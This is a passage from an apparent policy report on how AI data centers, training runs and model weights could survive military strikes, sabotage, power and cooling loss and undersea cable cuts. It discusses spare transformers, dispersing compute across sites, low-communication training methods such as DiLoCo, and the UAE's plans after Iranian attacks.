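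Backups inside the country also work only while some sites remain intact. If Ukraine had destroyed all six of Yandex's data centers, any backups stored only there would have been lost too.

A foreign government may be able to seize data stored abroad or demand access to it, and spies may find it easier to reach. Encryption helps if the owner keeps the keys at home, but then the owner also has to protect the keys from destruction. A government might reasonably prefer to keep several well-separated copies of a secret military model's weights at home.

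### How far these cases apply to a leading AI developer

None of the strikes hit a leading AI developer's main training site. The Gulf strikes are probably the closest case, because the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude. Kahn reports that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. AWS had many other sites where it could run customers' work, but a developer that does most of its training at its largest site may have no spare site of comparable size.

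The evidence on data loss applies best to AI. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Yandex Cloud may have lost 50,000 times as much data. The files engineers save to restart a training run are several times larger than the weights alone, but still small enough to copy to several distant sites. Keeping such copies is an inexpensive precaution against losing an important model in a strike.

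The evidence also applies, with some adjustment, to running finished models. Careem could move overnight because AWS had free capacity in other regions. An AI developer could load its model's weights onto chips in another region almost as easily, but AI chips are scarcer than ordinary servers, and most may already be in use. If it couldn't get enough chips, the developer could keep serving its most important users and turn others away, which is roughly what a government would want in a war.

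The effect on AI training is the hardest to judge. The strikes of 2026 stopped entire sites, but those sites were far smaller than the largest AI campuses. The same attack on a campus spread over several square miles might disable a few buildings and leave the rest usable, as the strike on Kaluga disabled several modules but not the whole site. An interrupted training run could then restart on the remaining chips if the shared power, cooling and network still worked.

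These repair times may not apply to an American developer at all. Yandex had to work around sanctions, and AWS had to rebuild under the threat of another attack. An American developer hit once, far from any front, could buy parts more easily than Yandex and rebuild more safely than AWS. If the attacker kept returning, as Iran did in Bahrain, the developer could face a longer outage than either company did. Investors might also stay away. By September, the UAE was already revising its plans for the Stargate campus.

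Better evidence on repairs should arrive in 2027. AWS has promised an update on Bahrain early in the year, and the six months estimated for Yandex's new equipment end in about April.

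## Whether cutting power, cooling or undersea cables can stop AI systems

The strikes of 2026 stopped data centers by hitting the buildings or the ground beside them. An attacker might also stop computers by cutting off their electricity or cooling, or separate them from distant users by damaging undersea cables. The chips would usually survive, so the interruption would last only until the owner restored what was cut off or found a substitute.

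### How long a site can run without the grid

Most data centers get their electricity from the public grid. If the grid fails, batteries supply the computers until diesel generators are running, which takes one to several minutes, according to Introl's *Backup Power Strategy for AI*. After that, the site can run as long as it has fuel.

Data centers have no agreed standard for how much backup generator fuel to keep. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives a maximum of 96 hours from on-site tanks, while Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* gives about 48 as the usual figure. A BloombergNEF analyst quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* said some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours of backup because the Texas grid operator may ask large users to disconnect when electricity is scarce.

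A small data center can easily extend this time by ordering more diesel. Generators burn about 73 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 10 MW site at full load uses about 17,500 gallons a day, or roughly two 9,000-gallon road tankers. A 500 MW site needs about 97 tankers a day, or one every 15 minutes. A 1,240 MW site, as large as today's biggest, would need one every six minutes. The burn rate comes from Enchanted Rock, which sells gas-powered backup and has an interest in making diesel look impractical, but the conclusion would be much the same if the true rate were a fifth lower.

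However, the owner can make backup fuel last longer by running less. A site with enough diesel for 48 hours at full load could run for up to 20 days at a tenth of that load, though lighting, pumps and other overheads would shorten that somewhat. A developer could pause its training runs and serve only its most important users until the grid returns. An attacker therefore needs a much longer blackout to take a model offline completely than to stop a large training run.

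### Power plants on the site

Some developers are building their own power plants, mainly because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that large technology companies also promised the White House in March 2026 that they would build, bring or buy the power they need. A site with its own plant can keep computing through a blackout of any length, as long as the plant is undamaged and its fuel keeps arriving.

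This independence is expensive because engineers have to build more generating capacity than the site uses, so that the site can keep running when it loses a generator or shuts one down for maintenance. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that gas plants need 30% to 70% extra capacity. A 1,000 MW data center with fifteen 100 MW gas generators, for example, has 50% extra. It can lose five generators and still run at full load, and if it loses ten, it can still run half its chips.

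IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that gas plants at data centers will supply roughly 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, but finds that most data center operators still prefer the grid. Many of the proposed plants may never be built. *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's summary of the agency's findings, reports 70 GW of proposals but 5.6 GW under construction.

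A gas plant also replaces a site's dependence on the grid with dependence on a fuel supply. Owners can store days of diesel in tanks, but gas usually arrives by pipeline and is much harder to store in large amounts. A site with its own plant is safer from an attack on the grid, but could take longer to recover if an attacker destroyed the plant. New gas turbines take about five years to arrive, according to the same summary, longer than the typical wait for a transformer.

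Batteries can cover short gaps in a data center's power supply, but they cannot replace a power station for a week unless something recharges them. Chediak and Ma (2026), in *Data centers are finding a surprising way to deploy batteries*, cite announcements of 4.9 GW of storage alongside fossil-fuel plants at data centers. But much of the demand for batteries comes from the need to smooth swings in power use. Thousands of AI chips start and stop together, and the IEA notes that a site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

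The best protection is probably to have grid power, an on-site power plant and stored fuel, since an attacker would have to interrupt all three. Few owners would pay for all three to guard against ordinary accidents, but a government might if it considered the site essential.

### The wait for large transformers

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, and transformers reduce the voltage before customers use it. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers often build them to order. If an attack destroys one and no suitable spare is available, replacing it can take years.

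*24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that large transformers took 7 to 14 months to arrive before the pandemic and now take more than 24 months in most major markets, with waits for some specialized units approaching 36 to 48 months. A survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average American waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reported signs of improvement. But in May 2026, *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (ESS News) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

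Not everyone accepts that there is a transformer shortage. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* quotes Patrick Tarver, who arranges sales for several manufacturers and says he can deliver a standard transformer within 12 to 14 months of a customer approving the drawings. Tarver thinks electricity companies wait longer because they buy only from familiar suppliers. He profits when they look elsewhere, and the magazine could not confirm his account. Even so, a buyer in an emergency would presumably relax its usual rules, so an attacked site's wait may be closer to his estimate than to the average.

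New factories should help. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open what would be the largest American plant of this kind by 2028. But demand has more than doubled since 2019, partly because of data centers.

A blackout could be shorter than these waits, which measure the time a customer spends in the queue. A large site usually has more than one transformer, and grid companies keep some spares and can often send power by another route. A government can also move a damaged site to the front of the queue. In April 2026, President Trump formally found that grid equipment and its supply chain were essential to American national defense, which suggests that the US government would treat a major AI site as a priority.

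A spare transformer is useful only if it fits the grid. IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, a study of the lessons from Ukraine, describes two transformers from Lithuania that Ukrainian engineers could install immediately because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltages. Many other donated units needed extra engineering work before they could be installed. Ukraine has since created a national reserve of transformers. Austria's grid operator has reduced its large transformers to four standard designs, so one spare can be used in many places. A country could protect its data centers in the same way for a small fraction of what the data centers cost.

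If every alternative failed, the owner would have to wait 128 weeks, or more than 29 months, for a new transformer. A country whose compute doubles every nine months would have nearly ten times as much by then, and the idle chips would be close to obsolete. A sensible owner would move them to another hall with enough power if it could find one, as Yandex did with its supercomputers.

### Four winters of attacks on Ukraine's grid

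Russia's campaign against Ukraine is the longest recent test of whether bombing can shut down a modern grid. The IEA reports that Russia attacked Ukraine's energy system 4,500 times in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Households went without power for 1,951 hours that year, or 22% of the time. Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 GW of generating capacity that it could turn on when needed, according to the IEA. By mid-January 2026, the system could supply only about 11 GW of the 18 GW demanded, and parts of the country, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day.

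Ukraine's grid never stopped entirely. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish research center OSW, estimates that attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity during the 2025–26 heating season, more than half of what was available beforehand. Even so, by mid-March households had unrestricted electricity on some days. Warmer weather helped, and in winter Ukraine had imported about a fifth of its electricity from its neighbors. OSW found that engineers could usually repair drone damage within several to a dozen hours, because drones carry too little explosive to destroy large facilities. Ballistic missiles did more lasting damage, and one large heat and power plant in Kyiv was a complete loss.

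Repairs have become harder since then. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reports more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November. Oleksandr Danylyuk of the British defense institute RUSI said the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage. *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports repairs that took four days while the strikes continued, and says only a third of Ukraine's transformers are shielded against them.

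A data center in Ukraine with 48 hours of diesel could have survived blackouts of 17 hours a day for nearly three days without a delivery. After that, it would have depended on the country's fuel supply. Just after the 2022 invasion, fuel shortages threatened generators at hospitals and telecommunications companies. But fuel traders soon found new routes, and in December 2025 and January 2026 Ukraine imported nearly a million tonnes a month, partly to run generators. A 500 MW data center running on diesel for 17 hours a day would burn about 60,000 tonnes a month, or roughly 6% of those imports. A government could supply that much diesel to one vital site, but it could hardly do so for ten.

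An AI data center might keep running through a national power shortage, because the government can choose who gets electricity. Ukraine already uses scheduled blackouts to save power for essential facilities. If it had given 1 GW of its 11 GW to an AI data center in January, it could have met 56% of everyone else's demand instead of 61%. People would have had longer blackouts, but the data center could have run without interruption as long as the lines to it were working.

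Attacking the national grid is an inefficient way to shut down a data center. More than 50,000 Russian missiles and drones left Ukrainian households without power for about a fifth of 2025, while a handful of successful strikes completely halted two Yandex data centers. Russia had wider aims, such as damaging the economy and wearing down the population, so the comparison does not mean its campaign failed. But an attacker that wanted only to stop a few AI sites would probably do better to strike them directly.

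The countries with the largest AI industries have much larger grids than Ukraine. PJM, an American regional grid that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, had a peak demand of about 160 GW in the summer of 2025, nine times Ukraine's demand in January 2026. China and the United States could not easily sustain a campaign across an ocean on the scale of Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid. Attacking the power supply to one site would take far fewer weapons but would leave the owner's other sites running.

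### Sabotage in peacetime

Small groups have caused local blackouts without missiles. In April 2013, unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took nearly a month and cost more than $15 million, but the grid operator rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. In December 2022, attacks on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, and Duke Energy took about four days to restore it to all of them. The Moore County attack did less damage than the Metcalf attack but disrupted customers much more because the local grid had fewer other ways to deliver power.

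Arsonists caused Berlin's longest blackout since 1945 when they attacked the grid in the southwest of the city on January 3, 2026. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, reconnected customers in stages. About 24,700 households were still without electricity on January 6, according to its *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026), and engineers finished a temporary repair the next day. Vulkangruppe, a far-left extremist group, claimed responsibility. German authorities also blame it for earlier attacks that stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin and cut power to a technology park.

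The Moore County and Berlin blackouts each lasted about four days. At full load, a 48-hour supply of diesel would have run out about halfway through, while a 96-hour supply would have lasted about as long as the blackout. With roads open and fuel available, a small data center could have refueled with little trouble. A gigawatt campus would probably have had to shut down most of its chips. It would have lost a few days of training, which matters little in a run that lasts months unless saboteurs attack repeatedly.

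### Why cooling fails so quickly

A rack of AI servers is about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027, the most powerful racks could each draw as much electricity at their peak as 65 households, according to the IEA. It compares the heat from one rack to the output of 30 domestic gas boilers. The power density of AI servers increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

If the cooling stops while the chips are still working, the heat has almost nowhere to go. For a rack with liquid cooling, the time until the liquid becomes too hot is roughly

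t = mcΔT / P

Here m is the mass of liquid, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, ΔT is how many degrees it can safely warm, and P is the rack's power. Suppose a rack produces 130 kW and its share of the pipes contains 200 kg of water, which can safely warm by 10°C. Each kilogram of water absorbs 4.2 kJ per degree, so the time is 200 × 4.2 × 10 / 130, or about 65 seconds. The pipes and metal parts add a little time, but the total is still only minutes.

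A larger water tank would extend cooling only briefly. Absorbing an hour of heat from a 1,000 MW site with the same rise in temperature would take about 86,000 tonnes of water, enough to fill 34 Olympic swimming pools. Owners therefore cannot store two days of cooling as they store two days of diesel. Instead, they install spare pumps and chillers (machines that remove heat from the cooling water) and give them backup power.

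Spare cooling equipment can fail all at once. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) described an electrical fault in a backup power system that shut down every chiller and water pump serving its data center, even though the laboratory had three sets of cooling equipment. Its engineers did not know at first why all of them had stopped. The building overheated, and staff began to switch off computers to reduce the heat. They restarted the machines once power and cooling returned.

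A much more costly failure hit a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, in November 2025. The site runs the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest exchanges for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets, such as gold or oil). Staff did not follow the usual procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded. Trading stopped for more than 10 hours, although the site never lost power, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse.

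CME had a backup data center near New York but decided not to use it because its information suggested that the outage would be short. A data center's owner may make the same mistake after sabotage if the extent of the damage is unclear, whereas after a missile strike it would know at once that it had to switch to its backup.

Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* concludes that spare chillers give little protection when they depend on the same controls, pipes or procedures, and that denser AI hardware leaves less time to correct a mistake. Both points apply to a deliberate attack. But the Aurora case suggests that the damage from overheating can be limited. A 90-day training run that loses 10 hours finishes about half a percent later, plus the time needed to redo the work since its last save.

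An attacker could cause a longer outage by destroying the cooling equipment, as some of the strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf did. But that equipment is on the site, so the attacker has to get past the same defenses as in any other strike on a data center. Sites that cool by evaporating water also depend on an outside supply, but they can store some water, and newer designs often recirculate most of it. If an attack destroys only half the cooling, the owner can usually keep about half the chips running.

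Disabling the cooling interrupts a data center fastest, but cooling rarely gives an attacker a separate way in. The perfect software assumed here would stop a remote attacker from reaching the cooling controls through the network, provided that it also ran the pumps and chillers.

### How the internet survives broken cables

Undersea cables carry about 99% of international internet traffic, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union. About 600 are in service or planned. The cable industry counts roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. Most people never notice, because operators send the traffic through other cables while a ship repairs the broken one.

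Operators can reroute traffic from a cut cable only while the other cables have room. Suppose five equal cables serve a country and each is 60% full. Together they carry three cables' worth of traffic, so the country can lose two cables without losing any traffic. If it loses three, the remaining two can carry only two-thirds of the load, and operators have to decide which traffic to slow or drop.

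Recent cases show how much the repair time depends on access to the site:

| Case | What broke | How long repairs took |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic, November 2024 | Two data cables | Under two weeks |
| Baltic, December 2024 | Four data cables and a power cable | Weeks for the data cables, about six months for the power cable |
| Matsu Islands, Taiwan, February 2023 | Both cables to the islands | About 50 days |
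| Red Sea, early 2024 | Three data cables | Months |

The cable cuts in the Baltic caused little disruption because neighboring countries had plenty of other connections and repair ships could work safely. Investigators suspected that passing ships had dragged their anchors, but proving intent was difficult. In October 2025, a Finnish court dismissed the case against officers of the tanker involved in the December cuts, ruling that Finland lacked jurisdiction.

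The roughly 14,000 people of Taiwan's Matsu Islands fared much worse when two Chinese vessels apparently cut their undersea cables within a week of each other, although Taiwan's authorities found no proof that it was deliberate. Residents had to share a slow radio link to the main island until a repair ship arrived. Taiwan itself has many more cables, but a blockade could keep repair ships away for much longer than 50 days.

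Fighting in Yemen and disputes over permits delayed repairs to the Red Sea cables cut in early 2024. When more cables failed there in September 2025, Microsoft warned its cloud customers that traffic through the Middle East might be slower, but it rerouted the traffic and kept the service running.

In October 2026, two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel attacked it again. An officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards mentioned seven large cables under the Strait of Hormuz. One of the officials said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. Preventing repairs would be the most important part of such an attack, because even a cable that is simple to fix in peacetime stays broken if nobody can reach it.

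If Iran cut the undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz, the effect outside the region would probably be small. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reports that Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait. The Red Sea carries about 3% of international demand and around 10% of the traffic between regions. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thought Iran mainly wanted to frighten Gulf governments and American companies into pressing Washington to avoid another war, so the threat may be a form of deterrence by punishment. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* later reported suspicions about ships linked to Iran, but these do not establish that Iran has prepared an attack.

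### What a cable cut does to an AI model

Cutting undersea cables harms users abroad first. People and companies in a country that has no large AI data centers of its own and loses most of its cables may lose access to models that still work elsewhere. Banks and other businesses that rely on those models would be in serious trouble after a few days.

Text needs very little bandwidth. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a connection of one gigabit per second, far less than a modern undersea cable can carry, could in principle deliver about 20,000 such answers every second. A country with a few surviving cables or good satellite links could therefore keep using AI for text if it gave that traffic priority. Video and large datasets would be harder to carry. Rerouting traffic would hardly matter for most users, since an extra 10,000 km of fiber adds about a tenth of a second to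 a request and its reply, while a model may take several seconds or minutes to answer.

Cutting undersea cables also slows coordination between sites, but many of the tasks involved can tolerate delay. Moving a two-terabyte set of weights over the same one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours, so a developer could still send its model to another continent after losing nearly all its cable capacity. Training a single model across several sites requires much faster links, but a developer whose sites are all in one country can connect them over land.

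Cutting undersea cables would be a poor way for a government to stop a rival's secret AI project, because a training run inside one site can continue without outside links. The United States and China also each have their main data centers, engineers and most important users on their own territory, so neither needs an ocean cable to connect them.

Cable cuts could still be useful in a wider war. They could make it harder for an army overseas to use a model hosted in its home country, although armed forces also use satellites. They could also isolate an ally such as Taiwan, which would lose access to American models if an enemy cut its cables and jammed its satellite links. The best precaution would be to keep copies of the models on chips in Taiwan.

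### Which interruption lasts longest

A data center cut off from the grid loses all its computing when its backup fuel runs out. The outage can last years if a large transformer needs replacing and there is no spare. Restoring cooling or undersea cables usually takes less time.

| | Power | Cooling | Undersea cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve at full load | Two to four days of diesel | Minutes | Other cables with free capacity |
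| Usual recovery | Hours to days | Hours | Days to weeks |
| Recovery in a bad case | Years for a large transformer without a spare | As long as it takes to replace destroyed equipment | Months if ships cannot reach the break |
| What stops | All computing at the site | Computing in the affected halls | Access for some users abroad |

An attack could keep a site offline for years only if it destroyed equipment that nobody could replace from stock, the site had no adequate power plant of its own, and the owner could not move its chips. These conditions are most likely to occur together at a very large campus, because few other places could supply a gigawatt at short notice. They are also relatively cheap to prevent. If a set of spare transformers cost $50 million, it would add 0.25% to the cost of a $20 billion site.

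Attacking power also carries political risks that attacking cooling or cables mostly avoids. The Berlin blackout affected 74 care homes, and Ukraine's blackouts have left people without heat in freezing weather. An attacker who cut a city's power to stop a data center would harm many people who had nothing to do with AI and give the victim more reason to retaliate. A data center with its own power plant puts its neighbors in less danger, because attacking the grid would no longer stop it.

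## Whether spreading computing over many sites protects it

A developer with several sites can keep working after an attack destroys one, if the others can take over. The developer can store copies of a model's weights almost anywhere and run a finished model at many sites at once, but training one model across distant sites is much harder.

### Weights and finished models are easy to spread

An owner can cheaply keep copies of the weights in ten places. If an attacker had a 50% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten would be about 0.1%. Each copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, so the owner has to encrypt them all.

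Running a finished model at several sites costs more, because the sites that survive an attack need spare chips to take over the lost sites' work. The owner needs fewer spares as the number of sites grows. With two equal sites, the owner has to buy twice the capacity users need so that either site can serve all of them alone. With ten equal sites, the owner needs only 11% extra capacity to cover the loss of any one, or 43% extra to cover the loss of any three. In peacetime, the owner can use the spare chips for research.

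Part of training also consists of running the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored best. Different sites can run these attempts separately. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 on attempts collected from more than 800 machines over the internet. Making the attempts used four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. As developers do more of this kind of training, a larger share of their work becomes easy to spread across sites.

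### Why chips in a training run have to keep exchanging data

In the rest of training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results so that they all start the next batch with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips may need to exchange updates several times a second, and that each connection along the way adds a delay.

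Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across many sites. Epoch AI calculates that, over typical home connections, a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train, with each exchange of data between sites taking eight days.

Developers can deal with this by building much faster links or by exchanging data less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "distributed training" for a run that one organization coordinates across physically distant sites.

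### Training over dedicated fiber

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 data centers in the eastern United States. Each would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them in a ring. Together they would use 10 gigawatts, about eight times as much as today's largest site, and would train a model with 72 trillion weights in 100 days.

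Each batch would take about five seconds to process. To slow the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. The main obstacle is the amount of data rather than the distance, since light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fiber. Each update contains 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1.15 million gigabits. Sending that much in time requires links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

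Such links would cost about $410 million, with about $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for the switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion that the buildings would cost, and the chips would cost about another $150 billion. The run would take at most five extra days.

If the sites were equal and an attack destroyed one of them halfway through the run, the other 22 could finish it a little over two days late, plus the time needed to reorganize the work. If the whole run were at a single 10 GW campus, an attack that disabled the campus would stop it.

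Epoch AI's design is only a calculation, but companies already train models across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on more than 100,000 chips in different buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

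Longer distances also make communication between sites slower and less reliable. Li and colleagues found that data packets were more than 20 times as likely to get lost between Meta's regions as within a building. They also sent data through spools of fiber to test links of up to 500 km, and the time for most exchanges grew in proportion to the distance.

How much training slows when it is spread over several buildings depends on how engineers divide the work. They can give every building a full copy of the model and different data, or give each building different layers of the model. Li and colleagues compared the two methods when the links between buildings had a sixteenth of the bandwidth that the chips could use. Full copies were 28% faster for a model that uses all its weights on every word, but splitting the layers was 49% faster for a model that has 128 specialized parts and uses only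 a few at a time. These experiments used at most 128 chips, although the team also simulated runs with 100,000.

### Exchanging data less often

A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", greatly reduces the need for fast links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it exchanges anything. The sites then calculate their average change:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)

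Here M is the number of sites, θ₀ is the set of weights they all started with, and θₘ is the set that site m has reached. Suppose two sites start with a weight of 10 and train separately, one lowering it to 9.6 and the other to 9.2. The average decrease is 0.6, so simple averaging gives both sites a new value of 9.4. DiLoCo also takes account of earlier rounds, which produces better models.

Sites that exchange data once every 500 training steps need about a five-hundredth of the bandwidth they would need if they exchanged it at every step. But their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes some of their work less useful. Research cited by Epoch AI found that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to wasting about a third of the chips. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

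DiLoCo originally had another weakness, which matters more in a war. Every site had to wait for the slowest one, so losing a site could halt the run. In Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a coordinating program combines results from whichever groups of chips are available, without waiting for the rest. A group that returns after a failure copies the current weights and continues.

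Google simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year on average, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. A conventional run that could drop failed chips and continue on the rest spent 58% of its time on useful work. This rose to 88% when the chips were split into eight independent groups.

These simulated failures hit chips at random, whereas a missile would destroy thousands of chips in one place. But *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training also continued in tests after entire groups of chips disappeared. Douillard's team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

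The new version may also waste less compute than Epoch AI's figure suggests. Models trained in eight groups averaged 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. But a small difference in scores can mean a larger difference in the compute needed to reach them.

DiLoCo could also serve as a fallback if saboteurs cut the dedicated fiber. If a model has a trillion weights and its developer rounds each change to 4 bits, as researchers have done in smaller runs, sending a full set of changes over a link of 5 gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes. Sites that exchange changes every 500 steps, at five seconds per step, would have 42 minutes to finish each exchange. Nobody has published a test at this size. The coordinating program would also need a spare copy at another site.

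AI companies still prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Epoch AI explains that when computing is spread out, links between sites can fail, engineers have to manage a more complicated system, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A campus also gives companies more flexibility if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites as well as some that don't. But few places can supply several gigawatts, so Epoch AI expects companies to spread their largest projects over several sites. Spreading out to get enough power would then also provide some protection from attack at little extra cost.

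### Paul Baran's network for surviving a nuclear attack

Engineers faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when telephone networks depended on a few central exchanges that an enemy could destroy. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), written at RAND, proposed a network that would let several hundred stations communicate after an attack. It would be a grid with no center, in which every station could pass on messages for the others. Each message would be split into small standard blocks, and stations would send each block along the best surviving route. The internet later used much the same idea.

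Baran measured a network's survival as the share of its stations that were intact and still connected to the largest group of survivors, so smaller groups counted as lost. He defined a network's "redundancy level" as its number of links divided by the fewest that could connect every station, so a grid with twice that minimum has level 2.

He then simulated attacks on a square grid of 324 stations. At level 1, losing one station can cut off many others. At about level 3, almost all the intact stations stayed in contact even after extremely heavy attacks, and adding more links brought little benefit. But each network had a breaking point, beyond which slightly heavier attacks made it fall apart quickly.

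Broken links mattered much less than destroyed stations. If all the stations were intact, the network worked well even when its links were out of service about half the time. But when Baran limited each pair of stations to three fixed routes, instead of letting them use any surviving route, even slightly unreliable parts caused a marked loss of communication.

Epoch AI's ring of 23 data centers has roughly the lowest redundancy level. If an attack destroyed one site, the other 22 would still be connected in a line. If it destroyed two that were not neighbors, the rest would split into two groups that could no longer train together. Tripling the number of links would raise the network's cost to about $1.2 billion, if the extra links cost the same on average as the existing ones. That is only 1.4% of the cost of the buildings.

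Baran's finding about fixed routes also suggests that a developer should be able to move work to any surviving site, because an enemy may destroy the designated backup.

The comparison has limits, because a communications network is useful mainly for its connections, while an AI system also needs the chips at each site. If an attack destroys half of Baran's stations, the others can still send each other messages, but a developer that loses half of its data centers loses half of its compute, however good the surviving links are.

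Baran's stations were also cheap compared with the weapons aimed at them. He argued that a network could survive if the enemy had to destroy every one of many stations. An AI developer can afford dozens of large sites, but not hundreds.

### Ten weapons against one campus or ten sites

The value of dispersal depends on the leak rate, the share of incoming weapons that gets past the defenses. Suppose an attacker fires ten weapons at a campus that one hit would disable, and the leak rate is 10%. The campus survives only if the defenders stop all ten, so its chance of surviving is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

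The owner could instead divide the same chips among ten sites. If the attacker aims one weapon at each site, nine survive on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least seven do.

But the owner also has to divide its air defenses, or buy more. If it spreads the same defenses so thinly that the leak rate rises to 50%, the result is very different:

| | One campus, 10% leak rate | Ten sites, 10% leak rate | Ten sites, 50% leak rate |
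|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of capacity that survives | 35% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that at least 70% survives | 35% | 99% | 17% |
| Chance that some capacity survives | 35% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

If the owner needs at least 70% of its chips for a training run, ten thinly defended sites are worse than one well-defended campus. The two are about equal when the leak rate at the ten sites is 41%. But if the owner only wants to keep its model available to the government and the army, the ten sites are much better even at a leak rate of 50%, because one surviving site may be enough.

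The example also assumes that one hit disables the whole campus, but a large campus may survive one. If ten buildings shared no power, cooling or essential network equipment, and each weapon could disable only one building, the campus would survive an attack as well as ten distant sites with the same leak rate, and it would be easier to defend. Owners of large campuses could therefore get much of the benefit of dispersal by giving each building its own power, cooling and network equipment.

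Separate buildings on one campus are close enough that one very large weapon could destroy them all. They also face the same regional blackouts, and an enemy that finds one building learns where the others are.

### The UAE rethinks its 5 GW campus

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers have led the United Arab Emirates to consider dispersing a 5 GW campus it had planned in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses and putting some sites underground.

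Construction of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, began in 2025 as the first phase of a planned 5 GW project. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces named it as a possible target. Two people told Reuters that this phase would go ahead with extra protection and that the rest of the project would probably be spread over several locations, which would leave a fifth of the planned capacity in one place. Spreading out a project is much easier before construction starts, because afterwards the owner would have to abandon expensive buildings and power connections.

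The plan is not final. Reuters relied on six anonymous sources and could not find out how much the changes would cost or how much delay they would cause. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

Spreading computing over many sites would force Iran to use more weapons but would leave every site within range, as the strikes on two separate Amazon zones showed. The UAE could put its most important backups in another country, but the project's main purpose is to make the UAE itself a center for AI.

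### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers in space, mainly to use sunlight for power and avoid the limits on building on land. In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for its Starmind project. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) says each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long and orbit 500 to 1,002 km above the Earth. The first are to be in place by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*.

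Existing computing projects in orbit are tiny compared with data centers on the ground. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google will use it for a year of experiments, including tests of how the chips cope with radiation and extreme temperatures. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the startup Starcloud trained a language model in space in late 2025 and that Axiom Space launched its first data center equipment in January 2026.

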